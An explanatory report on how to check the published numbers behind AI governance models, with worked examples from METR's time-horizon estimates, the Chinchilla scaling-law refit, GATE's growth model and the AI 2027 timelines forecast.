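# How to check the published results of AI governance models

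## What is a governance model, and what can a check of it show?

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many disputes about it depend on things nobody can observe yet, such as how a race between developers would end or how fast an economy would grow once machines did most of the work, so researchers model them. A governance model is a formula, a statistical fit or a simulation whose output someone offers as a reason for or against an AI policy. Most readers of a paper based on such a model take away only its headline claim and never look at the table or computer run behind it.

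In economics, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that annual growth falls by about two percent once a country's external debt reaches 60% of its GDP. This gave governments a reason to cut budgets when they were looking for one after the financial crisis. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, recount that other researchers later found missing data and calculation errors, and that the corrected analysis showed no common trend across OECD countries. It is hard to establish how much the finding affected any actual budget, since austerity had other supporters, but it circulated for years before it was corrected.

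### Four kinds of model

The first example, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), is a game in which developers race towards a large prize. Each developer either follows safety rules, which takes money and time, or skips them, moves faster and risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. The paper's main claim is that in a short race, regulation raises welfare only when the risk of disaster is in a middle range. Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the AI race are hard to get. The field is still young, and according to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all arms race.

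Other governance models are trends fitted to test results. Researchers give tasks to AI models released over several years and record how long skilled people need for each task. They then work out each AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, and fit a line to the horizons by release date. If the line climbs from one hour to eight in twelve months, horizons double every four months, and researchers can extend the line to estimate when AI will be able to do a month's work. Careful researchers give the slope a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The interval reflects the scatter in the data but not the possibility that the trend will change later.

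To make a simulated forecast, the modeller describes each uncertain input by a probability distribution, which sets out how likely each possible value is. The computer draws a value for every input, runs the model forward, stores the outcome and repeats the process, perhaps thousands of times. Someone else can obtain the same draws later by using the same random seed, the starting number that fixes their sequence. A different seed would shift the result a little, and that shift is the Monte Carlo error. RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran such simulations on a growth model covering 2025 to 2045. In the simulations, economies that adopted autonomous AI agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster, on average, than economies that limited AI to tools. RAND warns against reading the scenarios as predictions, and the agent scenario makes a large assumption for a governance argument,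 that someone has already solved the safety problems.

Finally, there are economic models of automation, such as *GATE* (2025), which the research institute Epoch AI published with an interactive version. In GATE, investment buys computing power, which lets AI take over a growing share of labour tasks. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. An imaginary planner decides each year how much the world consumes and invests, trying to make long-run consumption as valuable as possible. Potlogea and Ho report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that, with the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 and the best level of AI investment for 2025 alone is $25 trillion.

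### From an input to a headline

Many things have to go right between an input and a figure like 23%. One input behind that figure is ρ (rho), a parameter that sets how well labour on one task can replace labour on another. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the tasks that still need humans hold back everything else.

Epoch AI based ρ on published estimates of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another in an economy. The estimates range from 0.45 to 0.87. They describe the whole economy, but the model applies them to individual labour tasks, so even accurate estimates could be wrong for this use.

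Next comes a formula. Each elasticity σ converts to ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, so the two ends of the range become −1.22 and −0.15, and their average is −0.69. The paper prints −0.65. To see how much this matters, take the formula that combines the tasks:

combined labour = (average of Lᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Lᵢ is the labour on task i. Start with equal labour everywhere, then give a third of the tasks unlimited labour. Because ρ is negative, those tasks add nothing to the average, and combined labour grows by a factor of (2/3)^(1/ρ). That is 1.87 when ρ is −0.65 and 1.80 when it is −0.69. So the slip is real but small, and Potlogea and Ho found that even much tighter bottlenecks usually left the surge in growth standing. A formula of the wrong shape would be worse. Epoch AI concedes that the true relations between human and AI labour are probably much richer than one constant ρ, and change over time.

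Programmers then turn the formulas into code. GATE's program searches for the planner's best choices by adjusting five decisions a year over 160 years, or 800 numbers in all. The code may calculate something different from the formulas in the paper, or the search may stop at a plan that is not the best.

A run also needs settings, and a paper can report these inconsistently. In GATE's parameter tables, the default for returns to scale in software research is 0.0625, outside the range of 0.14 to 1 given in the same row. The explanatory text gives the default as 0.14. Two numbers were probably swapped in the table, but a reader of the paper cannot tell which one the published run used.

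After the run, someone copies the results into a table, chart or blog post, where figures from different versions can end up side by side. Epoch AI's *GATE* announcement (March 2025) put the planner's immediate spending on AI at 20% of world output, or "nearly $20T/year". By June, Potlogea and Ho were giving figures of 24% and $25 trillion, and they did not explain the change.

The last step is the headline, which tends to leave out the conditions attached to a result. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, distinct from its own view of the future, and rates the quantitative ones as much less reliable than the qualitative picture. Potlogea and Ho think 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely, but that is still the number that caught on. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* introduced it as the "headline grabber".

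### Five checks and their limits

Recomputation means calculating a published number again from the inputs and formula in the paper, as with the −0.69 above. It shows only whether the number follows from those inputs and that formula. Whether −0.65 is close enough depends on the tolerance, which is the largest difference that the checker decides in advance to accept as a match.

Recomputing a result sometimes reveals a mismatch without revealing its cause. RAND reports an average growth gap of 3.8 percentage points a year, which over twenty years would make one economy a little over twice as large as the other, but it also reports that the larger economy is nearly four times as large. This may not be a mistake. A few simulated economies that grow extremely fast could pull the average size far above the typical one, and the average growth gap would not show this. Checking that explanation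 would require the results of the individual runs.

A perfect match with the published results can also mislead. Suppose a paper assumes that each AI developer independently has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, and calculates the chance of at least one accident as 10% times the number of developers.

| Developers | Published risk | Recomputed from the published formula | Risk that follows from the assumption |
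|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 65% |

The main claim is that ten developers make an accident certain, so the government should license fewer. Every entry matches when recomputed. But the formula gives the expected number of accidents, not the chance of at least one. With ten developers, the chance of a year without an accident is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%, so the chance of at least one is 65%.

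Replay means running the original code again with the same inputs, software and random seed. It would not help here, because the code multiplies by ten and gets 100% every time. A replay can show that the published number came from this program with these settings, which rules out a mistyped table or a lost version. Gundersen, in *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, places a rather low value on such a match, because identical output from the same code and data on another machine shows only that the result holds on different computers.

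Re-implementation means writing the model again from its description, without the original code. It tests whether the description is enough to get the result, or whether the result depends on something peculiar to the original program. In the accident example, a second programmer who copies the formula gets 100% again, while one who goes back to the assumption and simulates ten independent developers gets about 65%. When two programs disagree, re-implementation alone cannot show which one is wrong. The statistician David Donoho and his colleagues made this objection years ago, as Barba recalls in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018). They argued that both sides must be able to compare their code and data in detail to find the cause of a discrepancy.

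Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when the inputs, the data or the form of the model change. In the invented formula, raising the number of developers to eleven gives a risk of 110%, which is impossible. Problems in real models are usually less obvious. When Potlogea and Ho made GATE's investors uncertain about how far automation could go, and also reduced the returns they expected from research, AI investment in the first year fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. That is a large drop, but 15% is still far above actual spending. Such tests cover only the variations that somebody thought to try. Epoch AI says that varying the parameters of its own model cannot fully make up for what the structure leaves out, such as competition between AI companies.

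Replication tests the same claim with new data or a new experiment, so a forecast for 2045 can't be fully replicated until then. It is the only one of the five checks that adds new facts about the world. Race models assume, for instance, that a developer who sees a rival cutting corners may do the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment that put human participants into such a race. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This supports the assumption about behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the boards of AI companies act like the participants, or whether the algebra in any earlier paper is correct.

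### The trouble with "reproducible"

Different fields use the words "reproducible" and "replicable" in opposite senses. Barba sorted the literature into three groups by how it uses them. The first makes no distinction. For example, a well-known 1995 article by the political scientist Gary King uses "replication" 96 times and the verb "reproduce" twice. A larger group, whose usage goes back to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout in the early 1990s, calls a result reproducible if others can obtain it again from the original data and code, and reserves "replication" for studies that collect new data. The third group swaps these two meanings, a usage Barba traces to a 2009 workshop paper whose author gave little justification beyond saying he thought it reasonable.

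Under the 2016 rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, a result was replicable if a different team obtained it using the original authors' materials, and reproducible if a different team obtained it after building everything anew. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) reports that the ACM later swapped the two terms after discussions with a standards body. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) dates the change to 2020. A paper from 2018 and a paper from 2022 can therefore both follow ACM usage and mean different things by "replicable".

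Gundersen, by contrast, calls a result reproducible if independent researchers, working from the original team's documentation, reach the same conclusion. Their output and analysis may differ, so a study can be reproducible even if none of the numbers match. The term "recomputation" is also ambiguous, because some of the machine-learning literature surveyed in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) treats it as a synonym for reproducibility in general.

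The rest of this report uses the names of the five checks only as defined above. "Replay" covers what Claerbout's followers call reproducing a result, and "replication" always involves new data or a new experiment. "Reproducible" appears only where a source uses it, with an explanation of what the source means. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe economists as attempting to replicate Reinhart and Rogoff's debt figures, but in this report's terms those economists were mostly doing recomputation.

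## What can be checked with only the published paper?

An outsider can recompute a paper's numbers with little more than the paper and a calculator, and for many papers this is the only check possible. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict an AI model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Only 19 of the papers came with analysis code, and only 17 with the scores or saved AI models used to fit the formulas.

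The easiest thing to check is whether the abstract, the text and the tables agree. In that same survey, the abstract mentions "over 50 papers" and the summary table has 51, but the text gives the number of papers with code as 19 out of 42. It also describes the 23 papers that do not explain how they fitted their curve as "a little over half", which is true of 42 papers (55%) but not of 51 (45%). Most likely, the survey grew and these two phrases were not updated. The effect is small, since the share of papers with code is 37% rather than the 45% implied by the text.

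A news story can also misstate what a number counts. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that a well-known test of AI models "only covers 14 samples", but the test had 170 tasks. The 14 seems to be the number of tasks that take people between one and four hours, a figure that a commenter mentioned in the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*.

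### Sums, rates and rounding

The test belongs to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a new table of time horizons, after enlarging its set of tasks and measuring 14 AI models again. METR shares its code and data, but readers can check much of the announcement without them.

| METR's figure | Recalculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
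| 228 tasks, after removing 15 from 170 and adding 73 | 170 − 15 + 73 = 228 | Match |
| 53 updated tasks, in groups of 27, 13 and 13 | 27 + 13 + 13 = 53 | Match |
| Upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 is now 2.3 times the estimate | 729 / 320 = 2.28 | Match |
| Claude Opus 4 rises from 86 to 101 minutes, +18% | 101 / 86 = 1.174, or +17% | Match, allowing for rounding |
| Doubling time of 196 days, "7 months" | 196 / 30.4 = 6.4 months | Loose |
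| Doubling time falls from 165 to 131 days, "20% more rapid" | 165 / 131 = 1.26 | 26% more rapid |

The printed 18% rise in the Claude Opus 4 row is consistent with the printed horizons of 86 and 101 if we allow for rounding, although those two figures give 17.4%. METR presumably calculated the percentage from unrounded horizons. The 86 could have been rounded from anything between 85.5 and 86.5, and the 101 from anything between 100.5 and 101.5, so the true rise is between 16.2% and 18.7%. A reader can check almost any published calculation this way, by finding the range each input could have been rounded from and recalculating at the extremes. There is reason to object only if the published result falls outside the recalculated range.

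The discrepancy in the last row comes from confusing a time with a rate, and rounding can't explain it. A doubling time that is 21% shorter means 26% more doublings per year. In one year, horizons grow by a factor of about 4.6 at the old pace and 6.9 at the new one, so "20% more rapid" understates METR's own finding.

The "7 months" label was probably carried over from METR's first dataset, from March 2025, in which horizons doubled about every seven months. The error is harmless in conversation, but it compounds in a forecast. Over five years, horizons that double every seven months grow about 380-fold, while those that double every 196 days grow about 640-fold.

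### Impossible p-values and impossible means

Some governance models rest on expert surveys, or on experiments with people such as the AI race experiment described earlier. Papers on these often report p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. Papers usually print the p-value alongside a test statistic (how large the effect is compared with the noise) and the degrees of freedom (roughly, the sample size minus the number of quantities estimated). For a standard test, these two numbers determine the p-value, so anyone can recalculate it.

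The program statcheck, described in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015), automates this. It converts the article to plain text, finds results written in the American Psychological Association's standard format, recalculates each p-value, and compares it with the printed one. It flags an inconsistency if the two values differ, and a gross inconsistency if the difference also moves the result across the .05 threshold.

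The program statcheck does not flag "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05" as a gross inconsistency, even though a t of exactly 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = .055. The printed 2.0 could have been rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, which gives p-values between .0498 and .0613, and some of that range is below .05. Statcheck would flag "t(28) = 1.8, p < .05", because every t that rounds to 1.8 gives a p-value above .07.

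Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles and extracted about 258,000 results. Half of the articles with usable results contained at least one inconsistency, and one in eight contained a gross one. A typical article had eleven results, so the share of individual results that are wrong is much lower. It was 4.3% in a set of 49 articles that other researchers had checked by hand.

A flag is only a reason to look at the result. The 1.8 above would be consistent if the test were one-tailed, meaning that it counts extremes in only one direction, which would give a p-value of about .04. The program searches the article for words like "one-tailed" and allows for them, but authors do not always include them. It also does not account for corrections for multiple testing, which legitimately raise p-values when researchers run many tests at once. For these reasons, *Data sharing upon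 request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, which used statcheck on papers from four journals, followed up every flag by hand. In *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews*, 12 of 36 tests of one type were flagged. Most of these were small discrepancies, such as .411 printed for .410, and none changed a conclusion.

*The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites validation studies in which statcheck flagged more than 83% of real errors and passed more than 96% of correct results. If 50 of 1,000 results were wrong, then at those minimum rates statcheck would flag about 42 of the wrong results and 38 of the 950 correct ones, so nearly half of its flags would be false alarms. It also doesn't read most tables, and it found only about two thirds of the results in the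 hand-checked articles.

An even simpler check, GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), works on means of whole numbers. Suppose 28 experts rate a risk from 1 to 7 and the paper gives their mean rating as 5.19. The ratings are whole numbers, so their sum must be too. A sum of 145 gives a mean of 5.18, and 146 gives 5.21. No whole-number sum gives 5.19, so something in the report is wrong. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, attributes most failures to carelessness and only rare ones to dishonesty.

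GRIM is more likely to catch an error when the sample is small. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible endings after the decimal point can occur, so a random typing error has about a 72% chance of producing an impossible mean. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't detect errors. *Statistical heartburn* applied GRIM and a related test for standard deviations to four papers from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab about people eating pizza, where nearly all the groups had fewer than 100 members. To give the lab the benefit of the doubt, it allowed a value like 0.125 to be rounded either up or down.

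A failed GRIM test doesn't show how much an error matters. The 2026 review *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models* ran the test on 11 animal studies and found possible inconsistencies in seven. Leaving those seven out hardly changed the pooled results.

The same reasoning applies to the success rates of AI models, since a model passes a test a whole number of times. In METR's March 2026 analysis of modelling assumptions, Claude Opus 4.6 has success rates of 83% on one task and 86% on another. Eight attempts cannot produce either figure. Six attempts can produce 83% (five passes) but not 86%, which takes at least seven attempts (six passes). So the number of attempts must have differed between tasks, and METR says the number is typically eight, "although there is some variation".

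### Recovering a curve from two numbers

A time horizon is itself the output of a formula, and METR prints enough to work backwards from it. METR models the chance that an AI model completes a task as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = β(ln h − ln t)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the AI model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each AI model, by finding the values that make its observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, x is zero and p is exactly one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

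horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The two horizons together therefore determine the slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, it reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. That gives β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371, or about 0.585. Rounding in the inputs leaves a range of 0.58 to 0.59. (The value assumes natural logarithms. Someone who fits the curve with base-2 logarithms will get 0.405 for the same curve, which is a difference of units.)

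A reader can also use the slope to test METR's explanation for the wide gap between Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons, which was "a flatter logistic success curve". For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the month before, the horizons were 173 and 32 minutes, which gives a slope of about 0.82. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore flatter, as METR said.

The slope can also be used to calculate the success rate the curve predicts for a task of a given length. For Claude Opus 4.5, the curve predicts success on 63% of two-hour tasks and 53% of four-hour tasks. According to the commenter in the forum thread, the model passed about a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours, many of them in cybersecurity, and about half of those between four and sixteen hours. Each group has too few tasks for this to refute the curve, but it shows why the 53% should be read as an estimate from a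 smooth curve fitted to uneven data, rather than as an observed success rate.

A reader can also roughly check the trend over time from its two end points. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in the January table. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 986 days later, on 24 November 2025, and has a horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged set of tasks. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, which works out to about 151 days per doubling. METR's own fit since 2023 gives 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. The two-point estimate falls within that interval, so this check reveals no gross error in dates, units or arithmetic.

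A calculation from two points can't replace the fit, however. It puts all the measurement error of those points into the slope and ignores every AI model in between. METR's interval runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 112 to 213 days, depending on which ends of the intervals are used. The result also depends on the starting model. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 has nearly the same horizon as the first, 3.6 minutes, but starting from it gives 116 days. Two points always lie exactly on a line, so they can't show how far the data scatter around the trend, as a fit to all the points can, or whether the trend is bending. It may be bending here, since METR's table gives a doubling time of 89 days for AI models released since 2024.

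METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current estimates, records that in March 2026 METR corrected a model-fitting mistake that had inflated some recent horizons. None of the calculations above could have revealed the mistake, because the printed numbers were consistent with each other.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

Sometimes the numbers in a paper do not fit together, and the contradiction reveals a real error. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between training a bigger language model and training on more text. They trained over 400 models and estimated the best balance in three ways. Two of these showed that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens (word fragments) for each parameter (an adjustable number inside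 the model). The team used this rule to train a model called Chinchilla, and the rule became widely known by that name. Google drew on it for its Gemini models, and forecasts of how much more computing power will improve models often rely on fits of this kind.

The third method fitted a formula for the loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The best model size grows with computing power C as C^a, and a reader can calculate a from α and β using a = β/(α + β). If a = 0.5, model size and the amount of text grow in the same proportion.

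The fitted formula in the Chinchilla paper implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The paper also gave an oddly narrow 80% confidence interval for *a*, from 0.454 to 0.455. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues investigated what had gone wrong. They did not have the results of the training runs, which had never been published as a table, but the Chinchilla paper contained a chart with one coloured dot per run.

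That chart was a vector figure, which stores drawing instructions rather than pixels, so the file contains the position of every dot. The axis ticks show how to convert these positions into data. If the tick for 0 is at position 100 and the tick for 10 is at position 300, a dot at 187.4 has the value (187.4 − 100) / 20 = 4.37. On a logarithmic axis, the same calculation gives the logarithm of the value. Besiroglu and colleagues read the model size and computing power from the dots' positions and the loss from their colours. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01, and one axis lacked tick marks, so they had to line up its labels by eye. They recovered 245 runs and left out five outliers.

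Fitting the same formula to the remaining 240 gave a = 0.513 instead of 0.454, and about 20 tokens per parameter. The third method, when carried out properly, therefore agreed with the other two. After publishing the first version of their paper, Besiroglu and colleagues traced the bad fit to two causes.

One problem was that the paper rounded β to 0.28, while a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. This small difference matters because β is an exponent. With 100 billion tokens, D^0.28 is about 1,202 and D^0.2849 is about 1,361, so the rounded value makes the data term B/D^β 13% too large and the predicted loss about 0.04 too high. Using 0.2849 closed most of the gap between the published formula and the data.

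The other cause was an optimiser that stopped early. An optimiser is a program that adjusts a formula's parameters step by step to reduce the total error, and stops when further steps hardly help. Hoffmann's team averaged the error over the runs when they should have summed it. This made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the optimiser stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed this publicly.

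The early stop also explains why the confidence interval was narrow. The team computed the interval with a bootstrap. They drew a random sample of the runs, with repeats allowed, fitted the formula to it, and repeated this many times to see how much the answers varied. The optimiser barely moved from its starting point in each fit, so the answers were almost the same.

Even without knowing any of this, a reader could have seen that the interval was too good to be true. The uncertainty of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many, and making it k times smaller takes k² times as many. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018 for a, which makes an 80% interval about 2 × 1.28 × 0.018 = 0.046 wide. They rounded this to 0.05, or 50 times the published width of 0.001. To narrow their interval that much, they would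 need 50² = 2,500 times as many runs, and 2,500 × 240 is 600,000. Hoffmann's team had perhaps 400 to 500. (The critique has a slip of its own here. It prints the sum as 240 × 2,116 = 600,000, but that product is 507,840. Someone seems to have squared 46 in one place and 50 in the other. The conclusion is the same.)

The unrounded exponents give a = 0.2849 / (0.3392 + 0.2849) = 0.4565, which is outside the published interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Readers couldn't have noticed this from the two-digit exponents printed in the paper, because rounding alone allows any value of a from about 0.44 to 0.46.

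One possible objection was that Besiroglu and colleagues' wide interval came from errors in reading the chart. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) largely removed this objection. Sun and Xiao's program reads coordinates directly from the PDF, which avoids the precision lost by first converting the file to another format. In practice it recovers three to four significant figures, and the limit is usually how precisely the axis can be read. On a published chart of carbon dioxide measurements, its results matched the official record to within 0.05% of the range. Sun and Xiao then recovered 115 runs from a Chinchilla figure, fitted the formula again, and got an interval about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the published width. This is strong evidence that Besiroglu and colleagues read the data correctly, but it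 is not a replication, because it uses Hoffmann's runs and no new models were trained.

The practical advice holds up. Sun and Xiao's central estimate of a is 0.50, so size and text should still grow together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and also found the guidance robust. But the formula is less precise than its published interval implies, so a forecaster who relied on both would have been far too confident. For training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, much larger than any in the data, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit.

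### Innocent causes of a mismatch

Many mismatches are not errors, and weighting is a common cause. METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that large families do not dominate the result. Suppose an AI model passes all 16 tasks in one family and fails four tasks that each form a family of their own. A reader who counts passes gets 16 out of 20, or 80%. With METR's weights, the 16 passes count for 4 in total and so do the four failures, so the score is 50%.

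The kind of average matters too. METR takes the geometric mean of people's completion times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The ordinary mean would be two and a half hours. METR also leaves out the attempts of people who failed.

Exclusions like that can change one number a lot and another hardly at all. When Besiroglu and colleagues put their five outliers back in, B rose from about 2,085 to 12,530, while a went from 0.513 to 0.512. Someone who compared only B would think the two fits were completely different.

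Two papers may also use the same name for different quantities. An influential 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing training text more slowly than model size, which contradicts the Chinchilla rule. Later researchers attributed much of the conflict to Kaplan's team leaving embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, out of its parameter count.

METR has published three bootstrap intervals for the same estimate of 289 minutes: 109 to 1,225, 110 to 1,268, and 104 to 1,285. The differences are probably Monte Carlo error from the random sampling, though a reader can't prove this from a paper alone. Even Chinchilla's narrow interval may have an innocent explanation. Sun and Xiao reproduced it by starting every bootstrap fit from the final estimate, a common shortcut that saves time.

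An innocent explanation is more credible if it reproduces the printed number. The impossible mean of 5.19 becomes possible if one of the 28 experts skipped the question, because 140 / 27 is 5.185, which rounds to 5.19. It is also possible if each expert answered three questions and the researchers averaged all 84 answers, because 436 / 84 is 5.190. The mean alone doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether someone mistyped 5.18. If the paper reports the number of answers to each question, that may settle it, but otherwise somebody has to ask the authors.

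## How is a published formula rederived and tested?

To rederive a formula, a checker goes back to the assumptions, as the authors state them in words, and works out which equation follows from them. This takes longer than recomputation, though the algebra is often no harder than what schools teach, and it can catch errors like the one in the invented accident example. The work goes roughly like this:

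1. List every symbol with its meaning and unit, including units the paper leaves unsaid, such as whether a month means 730 hours or a working month of about 167.
2. Derive the formula from the assumptions without looking at the published version, then compare the two.
3. Put in extreme values (zero, one, something enormous) and special cases with a known answer.
4. Look for places where the formula divides by zero or takes the logarithm of a negative number, and work out whether the model can ever get there.
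5. Wherever the authors simplified, calculate the exact value next to the simplified one and find out when the two drift apart.

### The AI 2027 curve

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of several supporting forecasts, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

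The simpler of Jurkovic and Lifland's two methods extends METR's trend. It starts in March 2025 from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central estimate of the length needed was 1.5 months, and Lifland's was 10 years. Jurkovic gave a 40% probability, and Lifland 45%, that growth would be "superexponential", meaning faster than exponential. They described this curve only in words, as one where "each successive doubling takes 10% less time".

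The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned that sentence into an equation. Let H₀ be the horizon at the start, T₀ the time that the first doubling takes, α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before, n the number of doublings and t the time since the start. (The critique has a slip at exactly this point, where it defines H₀ as a doubling time.)

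The units also need checking. Lifland and Jurkovic count horizons in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours rather than 8,766. The variable t is measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Another part of the model speeds up progress as AI begins to help with research, so a month of t can take less than a calendar month.

The second doubling takes T₀(1 − α), the third takes T₀(1 − α)², and so on. The time for n doublings is therefore a geometric series:

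t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … + T₀(1 − α)^(n−1)

To add it up, multiply both sides by (1 − α) and subtract the result from the original line. Nearly all the terms cancel, which leaves αt = T₀ − T₀(1 − α)^n, or

t = (T₀/α) × (1 − (1 − α)^n)

With T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, this becomes t = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n). Ten doublings take 45 × 0.651 = 29.3 months. They multiply the horizon by 1,024, from 15 minutes to 256 hours, which is just over Jurkovic's 1.5 working months.

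To get the horizon at any given time, solve for n and put the answer into H = H₀ × 2^n:

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

or, with the forecast's values, H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). As a quick test, t = 4.5 gives 0.9^(−6.58), which is 2, or one doubling.

The exponent is negative, so the formula divides by a power of (1 − t/45), and at 45 months that is zero. The horizon becomes infinite. Each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many of them fit into 45 months. H₀ only multiplies the result, which means that the starting horizon has no influence at all on the date of the infinity. T₀/α fixes it alone. (That is ten times the first doubling time, which is easy to confuse with ten doublings. By 45 months, ordinary exponential growth would have managed ten doublings.)

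The next table shows the time to reach each forecaster's central estimate, assuming a fixed doubling time of 4.5 months and leaving out the research speed-up and the forecast's other adjustments. The last two rows start from 15 nanoseconds, one sixty-billionth of 15 minutes.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
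| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 44.6 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 44.8 months |

A Reddit user ran the forecast's own simulation with the 15 nanoseconds as the starting value. titotal reports that the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, while the median moved to 2035. The median could move because more than half of the simulated futures used one of the other growth curves. The most likely date hardly depended on what AI could do at the start, which is strange for a forecast that extrapolates from what AI can do.

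Lifland answered this in an appendix from May 2025. He thinks the case for superexponential growth is stronger at long horizons, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth. That is reasonable, but the original model did not include it. Lifland then changed the model so that the probability rises as horizons lengthen, which moved the median of the simpler method back by five months. He also added some uncertainty around the 10%, which moved the median by one month. A larger change, of 13 months, came from a different part of the model.

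A defender could also say that the curve is only an approximation over a limited range. titotal raises this defence and accepts that an infinity somewhere does not make an equation invalid, since the forecast stops using the curve once the horizon reaches the length needed. This deals with the division by zero but not with the steepening before it. A doubling takes 1.6 months when the horizon is 1.5 months, and about 25 days when it is 10 years.

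Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon ran from 1 month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400. On the exponential curve, the two ends are 42 and 104 months away. On the superexponential curve, they are 28 and 41 months away, so that wide interval moves the forecast by only about a year.

A derived formula can also be used to check the verbal reasons given for it. titotal quotes a note from *AI 2027* suggesting that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the note agrees with the 10% reduction per doubling. (In working hours, the second step is about 1.7 times as easy, which is close enough for such a rough remark.) The critique makes a small error in a similar calculation. It says the curve makes the jump from one month to two "60% easier" than the jump from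 one day to two, but under the formula the jump takes 60% as long, which makes it 40% easier.

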